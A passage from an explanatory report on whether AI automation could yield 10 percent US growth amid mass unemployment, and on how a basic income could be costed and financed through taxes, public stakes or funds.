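If machines could replace workers completely, this limit would disappear, because companies can manufacture machines. In the simplest version, output depends only on the stock of machines:

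growth = share of output invested × yearly output per dollar of machines − share of machines that wear out each year

Americans invest about a fifth of what they produce, and the country's capital is worth roughly three times its yearly output. If 5 percent of that capital wears out each year, the formula gives growth of less than 2 percent, so replacing workers is not enough by itself. But if the country invested 30 percent of its output, and each dollar of machines produced 50 cents a year, growth would be 15 − 5 = 10 percent. At that rate, the stock of machines would double about every seven years.

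Growth would then keep accelerating if the machines also got better. If output per dollar of machines rose by 2 percent a year, growth would reach about 17 percent after 20 years, close to the 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's scenario in which machines become able to do every task.

AI could also speed up technological improvement by doing research. Finding new ideas takes more and more people. Charles Jones of Stanford University and three colleagues calculated that doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The number of human researchers can't grow like that forever, but AI researchers could multiply as the supply of computing grows. Better technology would raise output, which would pay for more computing and therefore more research.

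Some models with this loop produce growth far beyond Roubini's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's paper mentions work by Tom Davidson on growth of around 30 percent a year. It also says Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the odds of "explosive growth" by 2100 at roughly even if AI can broadly substitute for human labor. Daron Acemoglu, by contrast, expects AI to add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. His estimate covers the next few years and the limited set of tasks he thinks companies can profitably automate. The results don't contradict each other, because the models of explosive growth assume that machines can do nearly everything.

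### Why a few stubborn tasks could hold growth back

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones showed how automation can transform much of the economy without causing explosive growth, because growth is limited by the tasks that machines can't do.

Suppose that handling a claim at the insurance company is half reading forms and half talking to customers. If software reads the forms instantly at no cost, all the staff can talk to customers, and the company can handle twice as many claims. Making the software a thousand times faster would not let the company handle any more.

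If the whole economy needed its tasks in fixed proportions like this, automating half of all work would double output, and automating 90 percent would multiply it by ten. For the 2050 economy to be 4 times the size of today's instead of 1.8 times, machines would have to take over about 55 percent of the work that people would otherwise do.

Keeping growth at 10 percent is harder. If other improvements continued to provide 2.5 percent, the share of work left to people would have to shrink by about 7 percent a year, for example from 45 percent to 42 percent. If automation stalled, growth would soon fall back to 2.5 percent, however good the machines were at everything else. People can switch to products that need less human work, which makes 10 percent growth somewhat easier to sustain, but companies also have to pay for the machines, which makes it harder.

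In later work, Charles Jones calls the hard tasks "weak links" and argues that they could delay AI's effect on growth, even if that effect is eventually enormous. Also, as machines make some goods cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them and a larger share on things that are still expensive, such as child care. Rapid progress in the cheap goods then counts for less in GDP. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol.

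### American and Chinese growth

American output per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, through the arrival of electricity, cars and computers. Perhaps each technology only sustained that rate, and AI will do the same.

Roubini's first milestone has a precedent. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that growth averaged 4.06 percent between 1951 and 1973, though the population was growing faster then. The last ten-year period with average growth above 3.5 percent was 1992 to 2001.

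The American economy has had a few years of growth above 10 percent. Output rose by about 17 percent or more each year from 1941 to 1943, when the government was equipping the country for war. But unemployment had been around 15 percent in 1940, and much of the growth came from putting idle people and factories to work. Roubini, by contrast, predicts a boom in which people stop working.

China is the best evidence that a large economy can grow by 10 percent a year for decades. It did so on average between 1980 and 2010, while hundreds of millions of people moved from farming into more productive jobs. Companies could buy or copy machines and methods that richer countries had already developed, and by the end of the period China was investing more than 40 percent of its output. Growth has since slowed to about 5 percent. The United States already uses technology close to the best available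 in most industries, so it would have to invent new machines and methods to grow as fast as China did.

AI could make the comparison with China more relevant than it looks, because robots might give the United States the large supply of new factory workers that China had. The Chinese example also supports the formula above, in which very fast growth requires very high investment. China built factories, power stations and housing at the necessary speed, but a country already at the technological frontier might not be able to put them to equally good use.

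Technologists have predicted an American boom before. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote that the economy would soon be able to sustain growth of more than 3.5 percent a year. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), growth between 2002 and 2024 exceeded that rate only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Growth fell short of his forecast even though computers improved enormously, as he had predicted.

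### What economists and AI experts expect

The most detailed evidence on current expert opinion comes from a survey that Ezra Karger, Otto Kuusela and colleagues ran for the Forecasting Research Institute between October 2025 and February 2026. They questioned 69 economists, 38 superforecasters, 401 members of the public and 52 "AI experts", a group made up of 27 people who work at AI companies and 25 AI policy researchers.

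Everyone made forecasts for 2030 and 2050, both overall and for three scenarios of what AI can do by 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people.
- In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and can compress years of research into months or days.

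An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a 39 percent chance, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent.

The table shows the median forecasts for 2050. The last column combines the forecasts for participation and unemployment, and the figure for Roubini assumes that participation stays at its 2024 level.

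| Forecast for 2050 | Annual growth | 80 percent range for growth | Labor force participation | Unemployment | Adults with a job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, overall | 2.5 percent | 0.4 to 5.0 | 58 percent | 5 percent | 55 percent |
| Economists, rapid AI | 3.5 percent | 1.0 to 7.0 | 55 percent | 6 percent | 52 percent |
| Superforecasters, rapid AI | 4.0 percent | 1.0 to 7.0 | 55 percent | 6 percent | 51 percent |
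| Public, rapid AI | 4.5 percent | 2.5 to 7.1 | 58 percent | 6 percent | 54 percent |
| AI experts, rapid AI | 5.3 percent | 2.3 to 9.3 | 54 percent | 8 percent | 50 percent |
| Roubini | 10 percent | None given | None given | Up to 80 percent | 13 percent |

The economists' overall forecast of 2.5 percent annual growth is well above the two official long-run projections in the paper, 1.3 and 1.6 percent. But they expect even rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to that. The economy would then be about 2.2 times its present size by 2050, a little over half of what Roubini's path implies.

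The forecasts for work differ even more from Roubini's. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects labor force participation to fall to 55 percent, partly because the population is aging. The researchers attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI, while Roubini's forecast implies well over 100 million.

Some forecasts were much closer to Roubini's than the medians were. In the rapid scenario, a quarter of the AI experts gave a central forecast of 10 percent or more for growth in 2050. The economists' pooled forecasts gave growth above 10 percent a probability of about 5 percent in that scenario and about 1 percent overall. Labor force participation below 45 percent had a probability of roughly one in seven if AI progress is rapid. A quarter of the superforecasters thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that participation would be 15 percent or lower, which is close to the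 world Roubini describes.

Roubini's main disagreement with the economists is probably about how AI will affect the economy, not how fast it will progress. Differences over what a given level of AI would do to the economy explain 16 percent of the variation in the economists' pooled forecasts of growth in 2030, while differences over the speed of AI progress explain only 0.3 percent. Most of the remaining variation comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty.

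The economists gave several reasons for expecting modest growth. Companies take a long time to reorganize around a new technology, and power stations, data centers and robot factories take years to build. An aging population, lower immigration and international conflict could offset some of the gains. Some economists also pointed out that no developed country has sustained double-digit growth, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary.

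These are good reasons to expect slow growth in 2030, but they are less convincing for 2050. In the rapid scenario, companies would have had 20 years by then to adopt machines that can do most tasks as cheaply as people. Construction delays of a few years would no longer matter much. The stronger argument for slow growth in 2050 is about weak links, since machines that do "most" tasks still leave some for people.

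The survey has other weaknesses. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts invited finished the questionnaire, which took eight hours on average. The researchers also suggest that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical figures it displayed. Opinion about AI may already be shifting. In another panel, questioned in February and early March 2026, the median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20 percent chance, compared with 10 percent in the main survey. The economists' median forecast for growth in 2050 under that scenario was only slightly higher, at 4 percent. The computer scientists on the panel expected 5.5 percent growth and participation of just 50 percent.

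The survey is good evidence that 10 percent growth is an extreme forecast, but it offers little evidence about the economy Roubini describes, with "machines doing all the work", because nobody asked the participants about such an economy.

### Who would buy what the machines make?

In 2022, Roubini warned that lost wages would leave companies short of customers. That is hard to reconcile with his current forecast of 10 percent growth alongside 80 percent unemployment.

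The two can be compatible if companies and their owners invest what the owners don't spend. Suppose the economy produces $100 of goods. Workers earn $60 and spend all of it, while owners earn $40 and spend half. Households then buy $80 of goods, and companies have to buy the other $20 as new machines and buildings.

If automation cut wages to $10, the owners would earn $90 and spend $45, so households would buy only $55 of goods. Companies would have to invest the remaining $45, more than twice as much as before. If they invested only $30, $15 of goods would go unsold and companies would cut production because of the shortage of customers that Roubini feared.

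The government could close the gap by taxing the owners $30 and giving the money to everyone else. Those households would then spend $40 and the owners $30. Companies would need to invest the remaining $30, the same share of output that produced 10 percent growth in the earlier example. Some saving by the rich is useful because it pays for the machines, but it becomes a problem if they save more than companies want to invest.

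The central bank could also encourage investment by cutting interest rates, but it can't cut them far below zero. Besides, few companies would build factories for consumer goods if they expected consumers to have no money.

Roubini's two arguments are therefore compatible only if redistribution grows along with automation. In July he described a different sequence, in which growth first makes the winners rich and the government then taxes them. If his 2022 argument is right, a government that waits for 10 percent growth before it redistributes may never see that growth.

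Mass unemployment would also limit output. In the fixed-proportions example, automation raises output because the displaced workers move to the tasks that machines can't do. If machines took over 80 percent of the work and everyone moved to the remaining 20 percent, output would be five times as large. If 80 percent of workers became unemployed instead, the other 20 percent could do only as much of the remaining work as was done before, and output would not grow.

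So 80 percent unemployment and 10 percent growth can go together only if machines do nearly all the essential tasks and the people still employed mostly do work that the rest of the economy doesn't depend on. If machines do most jobs but people are still needed for important tasks, the economy could have a boom or mass unemployment, but probably not both.

### What 10 percent growth would take

The United States would need nearly complete automation and much more investment, perhaps 30 to 40 percent of its output instead of about 20. The extra investment would leave less to hand out. If the economy were four times as large and the country invested 40 percent of its output, households and public services would have about three times as much as today, not four.

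Faster growth would also require far more energy. The energy that Americans use per dollar of output has been falling by roughly 2 percent a year. If that continued, an economy four times as large would need about two and a half times as much energy as today. At 10 percent growth, energy use would rise by almost 8 percent a year and double in less than a decade. AI might make energy use more efficient or power stations faster to build, but builders would still have to find the land and materials.

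Finally, the gains would have to appear in GDP. Kurzweil explains his failed forecast by saying that consumers get much of the value of digital technology for free. A smartphone is hundreds of thousands of times more powerful than the computer that MIT bought for $3.1 million in 1963, but it adds only a few hundred dollars to GDP. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that free services from AI would do little for public finances, because governments can tax only what people pay for. If AI gave everyone an excellent free doctor and tutor, life could improve greatly while growth stayed near 2.5 percent. People without wages would need less money for medicine and lessons, but they would still have to pay rent, and the government would have little extra revenue to help them.

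## What would a basic income cost, and who could pay for it?

A basic income of $1,000 a month for every American would cost about 13 percent of GDP in 2026. If the economy grew as Roubini predicts, that share would fall to about 3 percent by 2050, provided the payment rose no faster than prices. If the payment kept up with average income, it would still cost about 13 percent. Either way, the government would need new sources of money, because most of its revenue now comes from wages.

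### Roubini's figure of 20 percent

When Roubini called a basic income "impossible" in 2022, he told Daniel that paying every American $1,000 a month would take "literally 20% of GDP". Based on official figures, it would have taken 15.7 percent. The U.S. Census Bureau (2022) estimated the population at 333.3 million, so the payments would have come to $4.0 trillion, and GDP was $25.46 trillion that year, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA). Roubini may have had an older calculation in mind, since the same payment would have cost about 19 percent of GDP in 2018.

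In 2026, paying everyone $1,000 a month would cost about 12.8 percent of GDP. The Congressional Budget Office's *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026) puts federal revenue at $5.6 trillion, or 17.5 percent of GDP, which implies a GDP of about $32 trillion. The population was 341.8 million in July 2025, according to the National Association of Home Builders' *U.S. Population Growth Slows in 2025* (2026), so the payments would total $4.1 trillion. Part of the fall in the percentage since 2022 is due to inflation. A payment that bought as much as $1,000 did then would now be roughly $1,130 a month and cost 14.5 percent of GDP.

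The $4.1 trillion equals almost three quarters of federal revenue, or about two and a half times what Social Security pays out. By Quartz's estimate, $10,000 a year would cost $3 trillion, which is 40 percent of the $7.4 trillion CBO expects the federal government to spend in 2026, not the three fourths Quartz reports. Leaving out children would lower the cost of $1,000 a month to about 10 percent of GDP.

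Roubini dismissed the amount as "nothing". Someone living alone on $12,000 a year would be about $4,000 below the official poverty line. A family of four would get $48,000, well above the poverty line for a family that size.

### Gross and net cost

These are all gross costs, meaning everything the government pays out. The net cost is lower, because many recipients would pay some or all of the money back in tax.

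Suppose a country has two people, one earning $20,000 a year and the other $180,000. The government pays each $12,000 and covers the cost with a 12 percent tax on earnings.

| | Earns $20,000 | Earns $180,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income received | $12,000 | $12,000 | $24,000 |
| Extra tax paid | $2,400 | $21,600 | $24,000 |
| Gain or loss | +$9,600 | −$9,600 | 0 |

The gross cost is $24,000, but only $9,600 moves from one person to the other. If the basic income also replaced $3,000 of the poorer person's food stamps, a 10.5 percent tax would be enough to pay for it, and the net transfer would be $6,900.

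Daron Acemoglu objects to this circular flow, and Quartz quotes him as writing that "governments should avoid transfers to the same people from whom they collect revenue". He has a point, because tax rates have to cover the gross cost. The richer person in the example loses only $9,600 overall but pays 12 cents more on every extra dollar earned, which may discourage work. A means-tested benefit may also discourage work. If it shrank by 12 cents for each dollar the poorer person earned, that person would have the same reason not to work more.

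For the whole country, the gross cost can be much higher than the net cost. Karl Widerquist, a philosopher and economist, estimated in *The Cost of Basic Income* (2017) that paying $12,000 to each adult and $6,000 to each child would have a gross cost of $3.4 trillion but a net cost of $539 billion, about 3 percent of GDP at the time. His estimate assumes that people who gain from the scheme give up 50 cents of every dollar they earn, a steep rate for someone on a low wage.

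Replacing existing benefits would save less than people often think. CBO puts mandatory spending other than Social Security and the major health programs at $955 billion. That includes food stamps and unemployment benefits, but also payments to disabled veterans and retired federal workers. Abolishing all of it would cover less than a quarter of the gross cost. Replacing Social Security would save more, but the average retired worker gets over $2,000 a month and would lose half of it. The government could instead count the first $1,000 of each monthly pension as the basic income, which would save roughly $800 billion.

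Net cost is a good answer to people who say that a basic income is unaffordable today, but it would be a much weaker one in the future Roubini describes. If seven adults in eight had no job, they would have no earnings to tax, so the government would recover little of the basic income it paid them, and the net cost would be close to the gross cost.

### What growth would do to the cost

Roubini would reply that the country will be much richer by then. The table applies the growth paths from the previous section, with the population held constant and all amounts in today's money.

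| Growth up to 2050 | Size of the economy in 2050 (2026 = 1) | Cost of $12,000 a year per person | Yearly payment that would still cost 12.8 percent of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roubini's path, reaching 10 percent | 4.0 | 3.2 percent of GDP | $48,000 |
| Reaches 6 percent in 2040 and stays there | 3.3 | 3.9 percent | $39,600 |
| Reaches 4 percent in 2030 and stays there | 2.5 | 5.1 percent | $30,000 |
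| Constant 2.5 percent | 1.8 | 7.1 percent | $21,600 |

The U.S. Census Bureau's *U.S. Population Growth Slows Due to Historic Decline in Net International Migration* (2026) reports population growth of 0.5 percent a year. If that rate continued, the 3.2 percent would rise to 3.6 percent, still less than the country now spends on Social Security.

A fixed payment of $12,000 would become cheaper relative to the economy as other incomes grew and its recipients fell behind. The payment is 13 percent of today's output per person, which is about $94,000. If the economy were four times as large, output per person would be about $375,000, and the payment would be 3 percent of it. Recipients could still buy as much, on average, as $12,000 buys now. But they would compete for housing with people whose incomes had quadrupled, and rents would probably rise faster than other prices.

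Even a payment that grew as fast as the economy would fall well short of replacing lost wages. Wages and salaries make up 42 percent of GDP, according to CBO. If four fifths of jobs disappeared, replacing that pay in full would take about 34 percent of GDP, nearly twice what the federal government collects in taxes. The government could instead promise displaced workers what their jobs pay today, with raises only for inflation over the next 24 years. If the economy grew as Roubini predicts, that would cost only 8 percent of GDP in 2050.

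The cost therefore depends at least as much on how the payment rises as on its initial size. Congress could fix the payment in dollars, but inflation of 2 percent a year would then reduce the value of $12,000 to about $7,500 by 2050. It could also link the payment to prices, as in the third column of the table, or to GDP, as in the fourth. Social Security links new pensions to average wages, but that would be a poor choice for a program meant to help people when wages collapse. Growiec and colleagues recommend linking the payment to income from capital, which they expect to grow fastest. They also predict that the owners of capital would lobby for slower increases. Those owners would have a lot of money at stake, since on Roubini's path the difference between linking the payment to prices and linking it to GDP is almost 10 percent of GDP in 2050.

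The reports of Roubini's 2026 interviews give no amount for the basic income he expects. He is very unlikely to mean $12,000, which he called "nothing" in 2022. A payment of $30,000 would cost 32 percent of GDP now and 8 percent if the economy were four times as large.

The government might have to start paying a basic income before the boom that would help fund it. Martin Ford, who wrote *Rise of the Robots*, told Quartz that AI might become good enough to replace office workers before it is good enough to speed up growth. In 2040, before most of the growth on Roubini's path, $12,000 per person would still cost almost 7 percent of GDP.

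### Taxes that shrink with wages

CBO estimates that individual income taxes will bring in about $2.75 trillion in 2026 and payroll taxes $1.83 trillion, together 82 percent of federal revenue. Payroll taxes come almost entirely from wages and pay for Social Security and part of Medicare, the health program for older Americans. The corporate income tax brings in only $404 billion.

If four fifths of jobs disappeared and the remaining workers earned what they do now, payroll taxes would raise about $365 billion in today's money. Social Security alone costs $1.67 trillion, so the gap would be much larger than the 2032 shortfall that prompted Roubini's prediction.

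Income tax revenue would hold up better, because people also pay the tax on dividends, business profits and gains from selling shares. The Congressional Research Service's *The FY2027 President's Budget in Historical Context* notes that this revenue rises when employment and asset values increase. In an AI boom, employment might fall while asset values rise. But investors owe tax on a gain only after selling. A founder whose shares rise by $10 billion can keep them, borrow against them for living expenses, and leave them to heirs, who owe no income tax on that increase.

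Rising profits do not guarantee higher corporate tax receipts either. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that profits rose by $384 billion at an annual rate in the second quarter and by another $206 billion in the third. Yet corporate tax receipts from October to April were 23 percent lower than a year earlier, according to CBO's *Monthly Budget Review for April 2026* (2026). By the end of June they were down 24 percent, or $86 billion, according to The Fiscal Times' *Deficit Nears $1.4 Trillion in Fiscal Year 2026* (2026).

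The tax law of 2025 is probably a large part of the reason. It allows companies to deduct the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it instead of spreading the deduction over several years. Some of the lost revenue is only delayed, since a company that deducts everything now has less to deduct later. But a company that buys more equipment every year can keep putting off the tax, and 10 percent growth requires companies to keep buying more.

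### What else could the government tax?

The obvious way to pay for a basic income is to tax capital, since the income would go to its owners. Today, even a 100 percent tax on domestic corporate profits, which CBO puts at 11 percent of GDP, would not cover a basic income costing 12.8 percent. But if extreme automation raised capital's share of national income to 90 percent, a tax of about 34 percent on capital income would raise enough to match all current federal taxes as a share of GDP and also pay for a basic income that had kept up with the economy. Capital owners would have 60 percent of GDP left, which is enough to finance the heavy investment that fast growth needs.

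Owners would bear most of such a tax. Congress's budget analysts usually assume that workers bear about a quarter of the corporate tax, because it leads companies to invest less, which makes workers less productive and lowers their pay. In an economy with hardly any wages, this loss of pay would mostly go away.

Companies could avoid a tax on AI profits by shifting those profits abroad. An AI company that earns $100 in the United States could transfer the rights to its model to a subsidiary in a low-tax country and pay it an $80 license fee, leaving only $20 taxable in the United States. Governments can limit this by acting together, but cooperation is fragile. More than 130 countries agreed in 2021 on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent, and in January 2026 they exempted groups based in the United States from its main rules. A government acting alone could tax companies according to where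 they sell, since customers are harder to move abroad than patents.

**Consumption.** Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) that governments should rely mainly on consumption taxes while AI is replacing workers. Their reasoning, as Growiec and colleagues summarize it, is that a consumption tax at a constant rate does not discourage investment. With a 20 percent consumption tax, someone with $120 can buy $100 of goods today, or invest the money at 10 percent and use the resulting $132 to buy $110 of goods next year. They still gain 10 percent by waiting. If the government instead took 20 percent of investment income, they would gain only 8 percent.

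Everyone who spends money pays this tax, including people living on a basic income. With a 20 percent tax, a payment of $12,000 buys $10,000 of goods. The poor also spend a larger share of their income than the rich do. The tax and the basic income together can still favor the poor, because someone who spends $600,000 pays $100,000 in tax and gets the same basic income as everyone else. Wealthy people can put off the tax by reinvesting, or escape it by spending abroad or passing off private spending as a business expense.

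Consumer spending is roughly 68 percent of American GDP, so a 19 percent tax on all of it would pay for $12,000 a person today. But governments exempt a lot of spending from such taxes, and European countries with rates of around 20 percent typically raise about 7 percent of GDP. Revenue of 7 percent of GDP would cover, or very nearly cover, a payment linked to prices on any of the growth paths in the table.

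Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to stop being enough if AI systems come to use a large part of the economy's output, for example to build more computers. Human consumption would then be a small part of the economy, and governments would have to tax the machines directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a resource that grows back, because a government that takes too much too early will have less to take later.

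A robot tax would be hard to design because the law would have to define a robot. A humanoid that loads a dishwasher presumably counts, but the dishwasher has also replaced human work. Companies would relabel their machines or buy kinds that the law left out. Computing would be easier to count for a tax, because the most advanced chips come from a few manufacturers and sit in large buildings. But an American company could rent computing in another country to avoid the tax.

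Another proposal is a tax on tokens, the small chunks of text that language models read and write. Growiec and colleagues consider it the least effective of the taxes they review. Software is easy to copy, so they expect it to become abundant and earn a shrinking share of income, while the chips and robots it runs on stay scarce and earn most of the money. A token tax might raise useful sums for some years and then bring in less. AI companies could also reduce their tax bills by charging less for the AI and more for something else.

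Companies would pass part of any of these taxes on to customers in higher prices. They would also build fewer machines, leaving less output to share. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, deliberately accepts that effect in its plan for countries to cap the production of robots and computing, auction permits to build them, and pay out the proceeds as a "Citizen's Dividend". Evasion would be harder because companies would have to buy permits before building.

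**Land and energy.** Landowners can't avoid a land tax by moving their land abroad, and the tax does not reduce the supply of land. But natural resources of all kinds earn less than 5 percent of national income, according to research that Growiec and colleagues cite. Taxing away all of that income would pay for less than 40 percent of a $12,000 basic income today, though it could cover a price-linked payment in 2050 on Roubini's path. Electricity use is easy to measure with existing meters, but taxing it would also raise household bills, and data centers could move abroad.

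### How large a share of AI's gains would the public need?

*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (Nayebi, 2026) calculates how productive AI would have to become to finance a basic income. The benchmark is a payment worth 11 percent of GDP, which is what $12,000 for each adult would have cost in 2024.

The model divides work into tasks that machines can do (42 percent) and tasks that people do, and keeps that division fixed. What changes is how productive machines are at their own tasks, compared with automation before AI. As they improve, a growing share of national income goes to their owners, and the government gets some of it:

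public revenue as a share of GDP = public share × (1 − operating costs) × machines' share of national income

Nayebi sets operating costs at 60 percent, based on estimates of OpenAI's margins and running costs. The public share is 14.5 percent, an estimate of what American companies actually pay in federal tax on their profits. So out of every $100 that machines earn, $60 goes to costs and the government collects 14.5 percent of the other $40, or $5.80. If the public share were one third, the government would collect about $13.

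Nayebi calculates that machines would have to become 5.6 times as productive at their tasks to pay for the basic income with the present public share, or 3.2 times with a one-third share. Raising the share to one-third multiplies it by 2.3 but divides the required productivity by only about 1.7, because each improvement in the machines raises their share of income by a larger proportion. Further increases in the public share would reduce the requirement by less, and full public ownership would lower it only to about 1.6 times.

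Both figures are uncertain. The first ranges from 4.8 to 7.6, depending on assumptions about costs. The second ranges from 2.4 to 4.4, depending on assumptions about both costs and how easily machines can replace people.

A more basic problem with the 5.6 figure is that machines would have to earn more than the whole of GDP, which is impossible. If the government collects $5.80 from every $100 that machines earn, raising 11 percent of GDP would require machines to earn 190 percent of GDP. On Nayebi's own assumptions, no improvement in AI would pay for the basic income unless the public share rose from its present level to at least 27.5 percent. A one-third share would be enough, but only if machines earned 83 percent of national income, which would make the economy about as automated as the one Roubini predicts.

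The assumption about costs makes the outlook too bleak, because most of an AI company's costs are income for somebody else, such as chipmakers and power companies, that the government can also tax. If AI companies had no operating costs, the present public share would be enough to fund a basic income once 76 percent of national income came from machines.

Nayebi's main conclusion still holds after these corrections. Better AI alone will not pay for a basic income if the public's share of the gains stays low, and that share may be falling. Corporate tax is about 11 percent of domestic profits, based on CBO's figures for 2026.

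Competition among AI companies could reduce the revenue from Roubini's plan to tax the winners. If many companies offer equally good AI, they will undercut one another, and the gains will go to customers as lower prices, which would help them directly as long as they had some money to spend. Nayebi finds that a monopoly would make a basic income easier to finance because there would be more profit to tax, but does not recommend a monopoly.

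### The OpenAI stake

Governments can also raise the public share by owning companies. Ma reports that Sam Altman's idea would give the public 5 percent of OpenAI and similar stakes in other AI companies, though it isn't clear that Altman's American rivals would agree.

If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, a 5 percent stake would be worth $50 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $150 to each American. If the government kept the shares and paid out 5 percent of their value every year, each person would get about $7 a year. Five percent stakes in ten such companies would pay each person about $73 a year. For a 5 percent stake in one company to pay everybody $12,000 a year, the company would have to be worth about $1,600 trillion, or about 50 times US GDP.

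The government already taxes corporate profits at 21 percent, which gives it a larger claim on OpenAI's future profits than a 5 percent stake would. The stake would bring in about as much as raising the tax rate to 25 percent for OpenAI alone. Roubini's "some form of socialism" would need far bigger stakes to replace a basic income.

Bigger stakes would have advantages over taxes. Korinek and Lockwood see broad ownership of AI companies as a kind of insurance, since the shares become valuable in exactly the futures where workers need the money. The payments also grow with the companies, without Congress voting on increases. Growiec and colleagues favor giving each citizen a stake in capital for these reasons, but insist that people be barred from selling it. Otherwise people short of money would sell to the rich, and ownership would soon be as concentrated as before.

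The government could accept the shares as gifts, require large companies to issue them, or take them in return for subsidies, as it did in 2025 when it acquired about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel. It could also buy them, but it is already running a deficit of $1.85 trillion, so it would have to borrow. Borrowing to buy shares makes money only if the shares earn more than the interest on the debt, and taxpayers would bear the loss if the AI boom turned out to be a bubble.

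### Alaska's oil fund

Alaska has paid its residents from a public fund since 1982. The state constitution requires at least a quarter of certain oil and mineral revenues to go into the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests in shares, bonds and property around the world. By 2025 the fund held more than $80 billion, or roughly $110,000 per resident.

The dividend that year was $1,000, a twelfth of the annual payment Roubini called "nothing". The fund could have paid more. The state withdraws about 5 percent of the fund's average value each year. It withdrew about $3.8 billion for the 2026 budget and spent less than a fifth of that on dividends. Most of the rest paid for public services, because the state has no income tax or general sales tax. Other governments with investment funds would also have to divide the money between cash payments and public services such as schools, and a federal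 government that had lost its payroll taxes would find this harder than most.

A national fund as large per person as Alaska's would hold about $38 trillion, more than a year of American GDP. Withdrawing 5 percent a year would pay everyone $5,500 annually. Paying $12,000 would take a fund of about $82 trillion. Alaska built its fund by saving a windfall from oil it already owned, but the federal government has no surplus to save and, so far, no AI windfall.

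### Trump Accounts and universal inheritance

The United States has begun giving some citizens capital, on a very small scale. Under the 2025 tax law, the government puts $1,000 into an investment account, called a Trump Account, for each American child born from 2025 through 2028. Parents and others can add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into funds that track American shares, and the children generally can't withdraw it before the year they turn 18.

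If the shares earn 5 percent a year above inflation, the government's $1,000 will be worth about $2,400 in today's money after 18 years, less than two and a half months of a basic income of $1,000 a month. Families that can afford to add $5,000 a year will end up with far more, so the accounts may widen gaps in wealth as well as spread ownership. The deposits cost the government about $3.6 billion a year, roughly a thousandth of the cost of a basic income. Nearly everyone over 25 in 2050 will have been born too early to get an account.

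The universal inheritance that Roubini mentioned in November would be a larger version of the same idea. Each person would need $240,000 to earn $12,000 a year at a 5 percent return. About 4 million Americans turn 18 every year, so giving each of them that sum would cost $960 billion a year, which is 3 percent of GDP and less than a quarter of the cost of a basic income today.

A universal inheritance is cheaper mainly because it leaves out most of the population. If the government began in 2027, the oldest recipients would be 41 in 2050, so a bookkeeper who lost a job to AI at 50 would get nothing. Covering everyone over 18 at the start would cost more than $60 trillion. Some young people would also spend the money or lose it on bad investments, and would then need another income. A universal inheritance could do a lot for people born after about 2010, but it would come too late for the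 workers Roubini expects machines to replace first.

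## Would other policies work better than a basic income?

While most people can still find work, help aimed at those who lose their jobs would probably do more good per dollar than a basic income. If machines took four fifths of all jobs, almost everyone would qualify for that help, and most alternatives to a basic income would either fail or become much like one. Free public services would be useful in both cases, and cash can't fully replace them.

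### Why cash, and why for everyone?

A government could instead pay only some people, require them to look for work, or provide services in place of cash.

The main argument for paying everyone is practical, since means-tested benefits reach only people who apply and can prove a low income. About one in five Americans who qualify for the Earned Income Tax Credit, which tops up low wages, don't claim it. The argument against is that a universal payment also goes to people who don't need it, so tax rates have to be higher.

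A negative income tax achieves much of what a basic income does, with smaller payments and lower taxes. Suppose the government guarantees everyone $12,000 a year and reduces the payment by 40 cents for each dollar earned. Someone with no earnings gets $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 gets $8,000, and the payment stops at earnings of $30,000. A basic income of $12,000 with a 40 percent tax on earnings has the same effect, because the person who earns $10,000 receives $12,000 and pays $4,000 in tax.

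A basic income and a negative income tax differ mainly in timing. A basic income arrives every month, and the tax office collects its share later. Under a negative income tax, a bookkeeper who loses a job in March may have to show that their income has fallen before receiving any money.

A means test is useful when a minority needs help and money is scarce. If seven adults in eight had no job, the test would turn away only people who still worked or lived on investments. The government could instead pay everyone and recover the money from those people through taxes. Requiring people to look for work would also make little sense, since there would be hardly any jobs.

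Cash lets people decide what to buy, and they usually know what they need better than an official does. But equal payments work badly when needs differ enormously. A $12,000 basic income can't replace health insurance for someone who needs a $100,000 cancer treatment. According to Quartz, Acemoglu calls replacing all other welfare with a basic income a "terrible idea" partly for this reason.

Free health care would become more important as jobs disappeared, because nearly half of Americans get their insurance through their own or a relative's employer. But the government decides which services to provide, and people would still need money for other things, such as groceries. Most people without wages would therefore need both services and cash. Roubini's own list in November included universal health care.

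### Help that depends on work

Wage insurance pays people who lose a job and take one that pays less. If a claims handler goes from $60,000 a year to $40,000, insurance that covers half the gap pays $10,000 a year, typically for two years. This gives the worker a reason to accept the new job quickly instead of holding out for the old salary.

The United States has tried wage insurance with workers aged 50 and over who lost their jobs to foreign competition. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive used the program's eligibility cutoff to estimate its effect. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of their results, wage insurance shortened unemployment by almost four months on average and raised total earnings by more than $18,000. The program also paid for itself through higher tax revenue and lower spending on other benefits. But wage insurance pays nothing to people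 who can't find another job.

Retraining helps most when some occupations are growing while others shrink, so that a laid-off bookkeeper, for example, can become a nurse. But it is hard to know which jobs will last. Someone who followed Frey and Osborne's ranking in 2013 might have trained as a software developer, which looked safe then. Retraining also stops helping once machines can learn a new occupation faster than people can.

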